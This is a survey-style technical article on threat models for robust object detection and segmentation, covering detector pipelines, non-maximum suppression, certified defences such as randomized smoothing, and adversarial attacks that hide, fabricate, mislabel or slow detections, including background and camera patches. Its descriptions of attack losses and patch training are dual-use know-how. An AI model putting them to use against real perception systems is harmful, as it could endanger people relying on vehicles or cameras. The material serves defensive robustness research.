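# Threat Models for Robust Object Detection and Segmentation: Which Perturbations to Allow and What to Guarantee

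## Object detection, segmentation and the parts of a threat model

Object detection finds the objects in an image and draws a box around each one. Semantic segmentation is finer-grained and assigns a category such as road, car or sky to every pixel. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and industrial inspection systems depend on one or both. Attackers can fool these models, for example with stickers that hide a stop sign from a detector (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023, *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*).

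Some researchers therefore try to prove that a model will keep working whatever an attacker does within stated limits. They must first decide which changes to the image to allow and what must remain true of the output. The field has usual choices for image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole picture, but not for detectors and segmentation models, mostly because of how those models work.

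### From image to boxes and labels

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, and the length of the list varies from image to image. Four numbers, such as the coordinates of two opposite corners, define each box. Most detectors also give each box a probability for each class and often an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. A segmentation model outputs one label per pixel, so an image of 1000 by 600 pixels gets 600,000 labels.

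*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced what became the standard two-stage detector. A convolutional network first turns a 1000 by 600 image into a grid of about 60 by 40 positions, each holding numbers that summarise the surrounding region. Each position has nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000 per image. A small "region proposal" network then computes an objectness score for each anchor and four corrections that shift and stretch it towards a nearby object. In the larger version of the model, these outputs depend on a window 228 pixels across, so pixels well outside a small object can affect its score.

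Most of the 20,000 candidates are near-copies of one another, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes many of them. It measures the overlap between two boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A square box 100 pixels wide and a copy of it 20 pixels to the right share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Faster R-CNN deletes a proposal only if its IoU with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.7, so it would keep both. About 2,000 proposals per image remain after NMS, and at test time the top 300 or so go on to the second stage.

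There, a second network classifies the contents of each proposal and adjusts the box again. Duplicates remain, so a last round of NMS follows. As *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes it, NMS discards boxes whose objectness falls below a threshold, then outputs the highest-scoring box left, deletes every other box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats these last two steps until no boxes remain. An attacker can target any of these steps.

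One-stage detectors, such as most of the YOLO family, skip the proposals and predict boxes and labels in a single pass. DETR, a transformer detector that Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, has a fixed number of output slots, each of which yields either a labelled box or "no object". Training pairs every true object with exactly one slot and so penalises duplicates, which removes the need for NMS. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with about seven objects per image, DETR has 100 slots, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). Some YOLO models have since dropped NMS too. *YOLO26* (2025) explains that YOLOv8 relies on it but the newer YOLO26 does not. A proof technique that depends on the details of NMS will therefore not apply to some current detectors.

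### Precision, recall and average precision

A benchmark usually counts a predicted box as correct if its label is right and its IoU with a true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Each true box can match only one prediction. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Suppose a test set contains four cars and a detector reports five boxes. Going down the list from the highest score gives this:

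| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | no | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | no | 60% | 75% |

Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number by averaging precision over levels of recall. In the simplest version, each of the four cars contributes the precision at the point where the detector found it, and a missed car contributes zero: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Benchmarks interpolate a little differently and also average over object classes and often over several IoU thresholds. For scale, *YOLO26* (2026), a later analysis of the same model, reports such averages of 53.6% and 56.5% for two strong recent detectors with no attacker present.

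AP is a poor guide to what an attack has done. If an attacker hides the first car in the table from the detector, AP drops to 0.42. If the attacker instead adds one false car detection with a score of 0.99, AP drops to 0.44, although the detector still finds the same three cars. The two values are almost equal, but a missed car and a phantom car are very different errors for a vehicle about to change lanes.

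### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) adds that the change must alter the model's answer but not a human annotator's. For example, if an attacker paints over a car until nobody could recognise it, a detector that reports no car is not wrong.

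A careful evaluation starts from a threat model, because the definition of a successful attack depends on what the attacker wants and is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks similarly.

An attack on a classifier aims for either any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Attacks on detectors have a wider range of goals. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks that make objects vanish (hiding attacks), produce boxes for objects that do not exist (fabrication attacks), or put the wrong label on a real object. Some attacks target speed instead of accuracy by flooding NMS with false boxes.

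The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they have the model's full design and parameters, to "black-box", where they can at most submit images and observe the results. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the white-box case, following the cryptographic principle that a design should stay secure even if its workings leak.

In an attack on a finished model, the attacker's capabilities are the changes they may make to the image. The perturbation set A(x) contains every altered image the attacker may produce from the original image x. Results for different perturbation sets are not comparable. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defence is claimed to withstand one type of change up to a certain size, an attack using another type may be worth knowing about but does not disprove that claim. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) extends the warning to the attacker's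 goals, since the success rate for steering a model to a chosen output and the success rate for merely degrading the model measure different risks.

### The form of a guarantee

With these pieces a robustness guarantee for a model F takes one general form:

> for every x′ in A(x), property P holds of the output F(x′).

For a classifier, A(x) is usually a small ball around x and P is "the label is correct". Xiang and colleagues write the condition as F(x′) = O(x), where O(x) is the output the model ought to give. The condition doesn't include the attacker's knowledge, because a guarantee that covers every image in A(x) holds however the attacker chooses one. The attacker's goal enters only through P, as any output that violates it, so A and P fully specify the guarantee.

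Two balls dominate the literature on classifiers. Images store colour values from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image in which no value differs from the original by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, an attacker may move every value in the picture by up to eight steps at once. The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole difference, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

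> √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ) ≤ ε.

An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, or of 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels. This allowance is tiny when spread over a full image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by a single step already produces an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real attackers badly, but defend them as a well-defined place to start.

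### Measured and certified robustness

Most published robustness figures come from running attacks. A researcher searches A(x) for an image that breaks the model, repeats this over a test set, and reports how often the search failed. This figure is only an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a better search might have succeeded more often. Better attacks have often defeated published defences. NIST cites one study that got around 13 of them and another that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. Random testing is even less likely to find failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

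A certificate is a proof that P holds throughout A(x). Certification methods that scale to large networks are conservative and sometimes fail to certify an image even though no harmful change exists, so the certified figure can understate robustness. True robustness lies between that figure and the one from attacks, which can overstate it.

Certified figures can be misleading on their own. A classifier that gives every image the same label never changes its answer, so its correct predictions are certifiably robust at any radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends always reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. The same caution applies to detectors, because one that never reports an object would have a perfect record against fabrication.

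### Randomized smoothing

The certification method that later work on detectors borrows most directly is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen and colleagues proved the standard result. Start with any classifier f. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, classify the noisy copy, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the most frequent answer. If f gives that answer with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every image within ℓ2 distance

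> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. That covers a change of about 5 steps to each of 1,000 pixels.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the results on the noisy copies, which has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. For this classifier, a change of length d lowers the probability of the top answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.3 could lower the probability from 90% to 75% at worst, and it reaches 50% at the radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method can certify a larger region from the same information. The provable region for Gaussian noise is always an ℓ2 ball, so the method fixes the perturbation set, whether or not that ball resembles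 what an attacker would do.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. On the ImageNet classification benchmark, their model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of clean images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images both classified correctly and certified, was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Doubling σ lowered clean accuracy to 57%, with certified accuracy of 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. At a radius of 3.0, σ = 1 gave the highest certified accuracy, which was only 12%, with clean accuracy of 44%.

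More noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. Later work reduced this loss of accuracy by removing noise from the copies before classifying them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, do this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and train the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's mistakes.

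*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without random sampling, objects that smoothing leaves a chance of error and takes too much computation. The first objection seems weaker to me. By the formula in Cohen and colleagues' analysis, with 100,000 copies, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the largest certifiable radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The second objection is harder to answer, since *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 GPU hours.

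Any program that approximates g also differs from it, because the program abstains, or declines to predict, when no answer clearly leads among the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still make the program abstain often. For a detector on a moving vehicle, frequent abstentions might do enough harm by themselves.

### What detection and segmentation leave open

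This machinery does not settle which A and P to use when the output is a list of boxes or a grid of labels. One open choice is where in the image the attacker may act. Unlike a classifier, a detector has separate targets that a perturbation can be near or far from. Chiang and colleagues cite an attack that causes errors with a patch that does not touch the objects of interest. A threat model for detection therefore has to specify whether the attacker may alter the object, its surroundings, or the whole scene.

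A threat model also limits how much the attacker can change the image. A small limit on the change to each pixel describes an attacker who tampers with the image file. A sticker on a sign changes few pixels but may change them completely, so the resulting image can lie outside both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls of modest radius around the original.

The last choice is what must stay true of the output. If F(x′) = O(x) is read literally, a detector fails when one box moves by one pixel, and a segmentation model fails when one label in 600,000 flips at the edge of a kerb. Chiang and colleagues instead require that the label stay fixed and that the box keep a minimum IoU with the true one. Other researchers require only that some predicted box still cover enough of the object, or that most pixels keep their labels.

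## How a changed image misleads a multi-stage detector

A detector computes objectness scores, class scores and box coordinates, then filters the candidate detections. A small change to the image can disrupt any of these steps. An attacked classifier usually fails only by giving the wrong label, but an attacked detector may also miss an object, report one that isn't there, misplace a box, or run slowly because the filter has too many candidates to process.

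### Proposals and objectness

If an attacker lowers the objectness scores of all the anchors around a pedestrian in Faster R-CNN, no box for that pedestrian reaches the second stage, which therefore cannot correct the mistake. Fabricating an object is harder in such a detector, because a stretch of empty road must first get a high objectness score, and the second stage can still reject it as background.

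*Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) attacks this first stage directly. The method changes the image in small steps to minimise two losses, which count only proposals that overlap a true object and score above 0.4. The label loss is the sum of the logarithms of the proposals' scores, so minimising it drives the scores towards zero. The shape loss pushes the predicted box corrections towards a very large value, so that any proposal the detector still keeps has the wrong shape. On 3,000 COCO images, the attack cut one Faster R-CNN's mean average precision (mAP, the AP averaged over object classes) from 59.2% to 5.1%, while random noise lowered it only to 58.7%.

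The same altered images did much less damage to R-FCN, a detector that the attack had not used. Its mAP fell from 60.1% to 54.5%, and to 47.0% when Li and colleagues added together perturbations computed for five different proposal networks.

One-stage detectors have no proposals, but many apply a similar test. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) attacks YOLO versions that multiply a box's objectness by its class probability and drop the box if the product is below a threshold, by default 0.25. If a box has objectness 0.60 and class probability 0.45, the product is 0.27 and the detector keeps it. If its objectness falls to 0.50, the product is 0.225 and the object disappears from the output.

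Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, showed how an attacker can choose the kind of error. Training a detector means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which adds up terms for objectness, location and class. TOG keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. It has three main variants:

- **Vanishing:** minimise the loss as if the correct answer were an empty list of objects.
- **Fabrication:** maximise the loss relative to the detector's original output, which produces a large number of false boxes.
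- **Mislabelling:** minimise the loss relative to a list with the original boxes but wrong labels.

A later version, in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), uses only the objectness term for the first two, because that term mostly determines whether the detector finds an object.

Chow and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by about 8/255. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector fell from 83.4% to 0.3% under the vanishing attack and 1.4% under fabrication. Under mislabelling, it fell to 1.7% or 4.6%, depending on how the attacker chose the wrong labels. The scores are all close to zero, but vanishing destroys recall, fabrication mainly lowers precision, and mislabelling leaves boxes in the right places with the wrong labels.

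### Class scores and box coordinates

One of the first attacks on detectors went after the class scores. Xie, Wang and colleagues introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) in 2017, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They treated a detector as a classifier that labels many targets at once, where each target is a proposal. DAG assigns every target a wrong label and changes the image to minimise

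> Σₙ [ score of target n's true label − score of its assigned wrong label ].

At each step, the method uses only the targets that the network still classifies correctly. It computes the change that would lower their sum fastest, scales it so that no pixel value moves by more than 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and adds it to the image. It stops when no correct targets remain or after 150 steps. For segmentation, the targets are the pixels.

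Detection was harder to attack because the proposals depend on the image. Changing the image makes the proposal network produce new boxes, which the second stage may classify correctly even if the attack fooled it on every old one. Xie and colleagues got around this by attacking many more boxes. They raised the NMS threshold in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, which left about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300, so almost any new box would lie within a few pixels of one they had already attacked. A Faster R-CNN's mAP then fell from 69.1% to 5.9%. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, mAP was 68.7%, so the damage came from the pattern and not the amount of change. New proposals are also a problem for defenders, since a proof that every original proposal keeps its label would not cover them.

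An error in the class scores can mislabel an object or remove it from the detector's output. Many detectors include "background" among the classes, and they drop any object they assign to it. A detector also drops an object if the attack spreads the probability over several classes until none passes the threshold.

Errors in the coordinates build up more gradually. If a predicted box is the same size as a true box 100 pixels wide but lies d pixels to one side, their IoU is (100 − d)/(100 + d). At a threshold of 0.5, the prediction counts as correct until d exceeds 33 pixels. Attacks can shift boxes further than this. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang changed pixel values by up to 8/255 to maximise only the localisation loss of SSD, a one-stage detector, and its mAP fell from 72.1% to 0.0%.

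### Non-maximum suppression

NMS can turn a tiny change in a score into a large change in the output. Suppose one car in an image spans pixels 0 to 100 horizontally and another spans pixels 70 to 170. A detector produces three candidate boxes, all of the correct height. Boxes A and C fit the first and second cars exactly, and B lies halfway between them. NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring survivor exceeds 0.45, the default in the YOLO models that Shapira and colleagues tested. An attacker then lowers A's score by 0.02.

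| Box | Span in pixels | Score before | Result before | Score after | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–100 | 0.81 | kept | 0.79 | deleted |
| B | 35–135 | 0.80 | deleted | 0.80 | kept |
| C | 70–170 | 0.75 | kept | 0.75 | deleted |

A and B have an IoU of 0.48, so the detector keeps only the one with the higher score. Before the attack it keeps A, which overlaps C too little to remove it, and both cars are reported correctly. After the attack it keeps B instead, so the box for the first car moves 35 pixels to the right although no box's coordinates have changed. B also has an IoU of 0.48 with C, so the detector removes C as well. The one remaining box has an IoU of 0.48 with each car, so a benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 would count two missed cars and one false detection.

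Without the second car, the attack would only misplace a box. The NMS threshold limits how far the box can move, because A and B can suppress each other only if their IoU exceeds 0.45. If the boxes are the same size, 100 pixels wide and offset only horizontally, the box can move up to about 38 pixels. A lower threshold removes more duplicates but allows larger shifts.

Attackers can aim for this effect. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, describe ShiftAttack, which raises the scores of badly placed boxes until they replace better ones. The sudden jumps also make proofs difficult, because the final boxes can change a lot even when every score and coordinate changes only slightly. This is one reason some certification methods treat the whole pipeline as a black box.

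### Too many candidate boxes

The neural network in a YOLO detector does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but the running time of NMS depends on how many candidates pass the score threshold. In the worst case no box overlaps another enough to delete it. NMS then removes one box per round and compares it with all the others, which for n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A hundred candidates need 4,950 comparisons, and 13,800 need about 95 million. (Shapira and colleagues call the worst case factorial, but this count is quadratic.)

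Phantom Sponges slows a detector with a single perturbation that works on any frame of a video. Its loss has three parts. One raises the scores of candidates below the threshold, another shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less, and the last preserves the original detections so that the attack is harder to notice. The perturbation increased total processing time by 45% while the detector still found 77% of the original objects. Producing more candidates conflicts with preserving the original detections. With all the weight on producing candidates, 19,200 boxes reached NMS, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. With a more balanced weighting, 13,800 boxes reached NMS and the detector found 56% of the original objects.

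Later work casts doubt on how much such attacks matter in practice. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews EVADE, an independent evaluation of four attacks on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so an attacker would have to know the exact target. EVADE also concluded that when NMS runs on a GPU, attackers cannot produce enough candidates to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a CPU, the result depends on how many candidates the model can send to NMS. YOLOv5 allows 25,000, enough for a delay of two seconds, while YOLOv8 allows 8,000 and stays under half a second. Gu and colleagues point out that limiting how many boxes NMS outputs does not help in the same way, because the slow work is done by then.

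Detectors without NMS avoid this bottleneck, but false boxes can still slow the tracker, the program that follows objects from frame to frame. Gu and colleagues describe such an attack, which left detection time within 1% of normal. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, total processing time rose by 9 to 47% with one common tracker, and the system met every 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32/255, total time rose as much as 13.5-fold with another tracker, and the system missed every deadline. A guarantee about boxes and labels would not rule out these delays, because a correct but late answer still satisfies it.

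### What happens when training targets one loss

The standard empirical defence is adversarial training, which attacks training images as the model learns and trains it on the attacked images. For a detector, the defender must choose which loss these attacks should maximise. Zhang and Wang studied this choice in 2019 for the classification and localisation losses of SSD.

Zhang and Wang first found that images altered to increase the classification loss also made the boxes less accurate, and that images altered to increase the localisation loss also led to more wrong labels. They give two explanations. Both tasks use features from the same underlying network, and NMS uses scores and boxes together. The shared features must account for much of the effect, since Zhang and Wang measured it before NMS. The image changes that increased each loss still partly differed, so an attack on the sum of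 the losses could pull the pixels in conflicting directions.

They therefore trained one detector on classification attacks, one on localisation attacks and one on attacks that maximised the combined loss. For a fourth, they made two altered versions of each training image, one per loss, and kept whichever gave the higher combined loss. The resulting mAP, in per cent, was as follows, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 in the attacks:

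| Training | Clean images | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | Proposal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Combined loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Stronger of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

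Protection clearly carries over between tasks to some extent. The detector trained on localisation attacks did slightly better against classification attacks than the detector trained on classification attacks, which in turn did better against localisation attacks by a wider margin. But the protection is uneven, as the results for DAG show. Among the four adversarially trained detectors, the one trained on the combined loss had the lowest mAP on clean images and under two of the four attacks. Training on the stronger attack for each image worked best overall, but accuracy on clean images fell by a third from the original.

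This training also helps against attacks that slow the detector down, although neither loss directly represents a slowdown. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied Zhang and Wang's method to a YOLOv5 detector and tested it with a latency attack called Overload. The mAP under attack rose from 4.5% without a defence to 49.4%. The paper's own method, which trains on objectness attacks concentrated in the background, reached 53.3% and lost much less accuracy on clean images. The objectness loss is a better stand-in for latency attacks. Perturbations that maximised it changed the detector's output in nearly the same direction as the latency attack, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means an identical direction), compared with at most 0.2 for the classification loss.

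### Evidence from 2026

Winter and colleagues tested how far protection carries over between newer attacks, using two measures that separate errors mAP combines. The first is AP with all classes merged, which shows whether the detector finds objects at all. The second is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. On YOLOv3, the mislabelling attack EBAD reduced the first measure by 19.5% and the second by 51.0%.

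They then fine-tuned YOLOv3 on images altered by one attack and tested it against the others. Besides EBAD they used Phantom Sponges and OSFD, which distorts the network's internal features and causes errors of every kind. These are the mAP figures, in per cent:

| Fine-tuned on | Clean images | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
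| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Each model trained on a single attack did best against that attack. Training on Phantom Sponges helped least against the other attacks, perhaps because every training image carried the same perturbation and the model could learn to ignore that one pattern. Training on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD came close to the best result against both.

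The attacks also differ in strength and method, so their aims alone may not explain these gaps. The figures may also overstate how well the defence works. The OSFD-trained model scored 73.9% on images from another attack, CAA, slightly more than its 73.5% on clean images. This suggests that the attacks were not adapted to the retrained model. If so, an attacker who adapted to it could do more damage.

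*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, July 2026) instead changes the network itself. It builds an SSD detector mostly from 1-Lipschitz layers, whose outputs never differ by more than their inputs do, measured by Euclidean distance. In a chain of such layers, a small change to the image can cause only a small change in the result. LipSSD constrains the shared network and the class scores in this way but not the box coordinates or NMS, so it provides no certificate for the final boxes.

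Lébé and colleagues tested LipSSD and an ordinary SSD on PASCAL VOC against six attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 3, which allows a change of about 1.5 out of 255 per colour value if the attacker spreads it evenly. The ordinary SSD's mAP fell from 78.7% on clean images to at most 2.6% under any attack. LipSSD had a lower mAP on clean images, 56.6%, but scored between 16.6% and 52.0% under attack. Its lowest score came from an attack that maximised the classification loss and its highest from TOG's mislabelling attack. Both attacks affect the labels, so knowing which stage is attacked is not enough to predict the damage. The mislabelling attack may be weaker here because it must make the detector give each object one particular wrong label.

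How much clean accuracy LipSSD loses depends on the task. On KITTI, a set of driving images with three object classes, it scored 76.8% on clean images, against 79.8% for the ordinary SSD. Under the six attacks it scored at least 65.3%, while the ordinary model fell to between 20.9% and 34.8%. But the limit on the change was 1 in this test, and the images were much larger, so a change spread evenly would alter each value by only about a seventh of a step.

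The team also combined a less tightly constrained version of LipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training and compared it with an ordinary SSD trained the same way. With an ℓ2 limit of 5, the ordinary model did better on the two kinds of attack used in training, by 3.6 points for the classification loss and 1.4 for the localisation loss, so it would have looked more robust in an evaluation limited to those two. The constrained model did better on the other four. Its lead was only 1.6 points against vanishing but 15.3 against mislabelling, where it scored 53.7% to the ordinary model's 38.4%.

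A threat model for a detector has to specify both the permitted changes to the image and the output failures it covers. The claim "robust to changes of 8/255" doesn't specify whether an attacker can still hide a pedestrian, invent one, mislabel or misplace one, or delay the output until it is too late for a car to brake. Training against one of these failures often helps with others, but the benefit varies too much for any single training loss to cover them all.

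## Which parts of the image the attacker may change

Anyone defining a perturbation set for a detector has to specify which attackers it covers, because different attackers can change different parts of the image. For example, a car's owner can stick a patch on its roof but cannot repaint the street, while someone who puts up a poster can change part of the street without being able to touch the cars.

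### The spatial limit as a mask

A mask m expresses this limit. It has one entry per pixel: 1 where the attacker may write and 0 everywhere else. If x is the original image and z holds the attacker's pixels, the altered image is

> x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, use this form with one fixed mask, so the attacker chooses only z. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, a certified defence against patches, let the attacker choose the mask too, from a set of allowed regions.

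Choosing the patch's location makes the attacker much stronger. A patch 100 pixels square fits into a 416 by 416 image in 317 × 317 = 100,489 positions, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them. A guarantee for a large region also covers every smaller region inside it, because an attacker who may change the large region can leave any part of it unchanged.

Four kinds of mask correspond to four kinds of attacker:

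| Region open to change | Example of an attacker | Out of the attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|
| The target object only | The owner of a car, with a patch on its roof | The road and all other objects |
| The surroundings only | Someone who puts up a poster | The target object |
| One region anywhere | Someone who puts a sticker on the camera lens | The rest of the frame |
| The whole image | Someone who alters the digital image stream | Nothing |

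A sticker on the lens stays in one place in the frame while the scene moves behind it. Within seconds it may cover a pedestrian, then appear beside one, then be far from all of them, so a rule that limits the distance between the patch and an object does not describe this attacker. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) presents a physical attack on detectors that uses a patch on the camera.

If the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, they could replace the image with a different photograph, and no guarantee could hold. A mask that covers the whole image therefore needs a limit on the size of the change, such as an ℓ∞ ball. Nearly the same problem arises when the attacker may change only an object's surroundings, because the area outside one pedestrian's box may be 95% of the image. Studies of this attacker allow either a small patch with any content or faint changes over a larger area.

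### Over-, close- and far-patches

ObjectSeeker sorts patch positions by their distance from the object. An over-patch has at least one pixel inside the object's box. A far-patch is more than 10% of the image height away from the object vertically and more than 10% of the image width away horizontally. Every other position is a close-patch.

The wording suggests that a patch counts as far only if both gaps exceed their margins. If so, a poster directly above a pedestrian never counts as far, however high it hangs, because its horizontal gap is zero. A patch's class also depends on the object, so the same poster can be a close-patch for a parked car and a far-patch for a cyclist across the road.

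Over-patches were the hardest case for ObjectSeeker. With one of its detectors, it certified 68.0% of the objects in PASCAL VOC against far-patches but only 22.5% against over-patches. Allowing every position at once gave the same result as over-patches alone. This may not hold for other defences. The set of over-patches contains no far-patches, so a guarantee against over-patches does not imply one against far-patches.

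### Why distant pixels matter

R-CNN, an early detector, cut out each proposed region and ran its network on every cut-out separately, so pixels outside a cut-out could not affect its class scores. Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO process the whole image once and make all their predictions from the shared result, which is much faster and, as Saha and colleagues note, more accurate.

The drawback is that each prediction depends on a wide window of pixels, its receptive field. A three-by-three filter extends this window by one position in each direction. In the first layer, a position is one pixel. Once the network has shrunk the image sixteenfold along each side, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so each further layer of these filters extends the window by 16 pixels in each direction. In a deep detector like YOLO, the window covers the entire image.

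In transformers such as DETR, a single attention layer can connect opposite corners of the image, because it computes the new features at each position as a weighted sum over all positions.

Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using pixels far from an object to identify it. If most aeroplanes in the training photographs appear against sky or tarmac, the network will learn to use sky and tarmac to predict aeroplanes. An attacker can then try to mislead the network about an object by changing pixels far from it.

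### Patches in the background

Saha and colleagues tested this on YOLOv2 with PASCAL VOC images. They placed a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top-left corner of each 416 by 416 image, covering less than 6% of it. For each of the 20 classes, they kept only the images in which no object of that class touched the patch. They then adjusted the patch for up to 250 steps to lower the class probability at the objects' true locations. When scoring, they ignored false detections at the patch, so any drop in the score had to come from objects elsewhere.

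The attack lowered mAP from 76.0% to 55.4%. Covering the corner did not by itself cause the drop, because mAP stayed at about 76% with a white patch, a patch of random noise or a picture of an unrelated object. The attacker also did not need to know the image in advance. Patches trained on half of the images, with one patch per class, lowered mAP on the other half from 76.9% to 56.2%.

The effect of these reusable patches varied widely between classes. AP for aeroplanes fell from 79.3% to 29.7%, while AP for dining tables barely changed, from 77.4% to 77.1%. On driving images from KITTI, AP fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people. The patch was always in the same corner, so an attacker who could choose its position could presumably lower AP further.

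Two simple defences worked only until the attacker took them into account. Blurring the image restored mAP under attack to 71.5%, but patches trained with the blur in place lowered it to 53.3%. A separate network could tell with 98% accuracy whether an image contained a patch, but patches retrained to evade it escaped detection almost every time and still held YOLOv2's mAP to 57.7%.

Earlier that year, Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, built a patch for YOLO that, according to Saha and colleagues, suppresses all detections in a scene. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes how the patch is trained. The attacker fixes its size and location, then changes its pixels to increase the detector's loss. Each step uses a different image and a random rotation, scale, shift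 and brightness, so that the patch does not depend on one exact view. This matters for a poster, which a passing car's camera views from many angles. The method worked on printed patches as well as digital ones.

Background patches can be inconspicuous. Li, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, made faint changes in a few small areas around the objects. They grouped nearby objects and gave each group three patches, each starting at a fifth of an object's size. The patches started at least a fifth of the largest box's side away from any object, then grew in whichever direction was expected to damage detection most. The limit on image distortion corresponds to a typical change of about 4.5 steps out of 255 per colour value for two-stage detectors and 8 steps for one-stage detectors.

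On 2,000 COCO images, the attack lowered average mAP from 61.8% to 36.3% across five two-stage detectors and from 49.1% to 27.8% across eight one-stage detectors. Random noise of the same strength made almost no difference. Part of this drop comes from false boxes that one term of the attack's loss creates in the background. But on the most accurate detector, a Faster R-CNN, a loss aimed only at the classes of real objects cut mAP from 70.0% to 38.3%, nearly as far as the full attack, which cut it to 36.8%.

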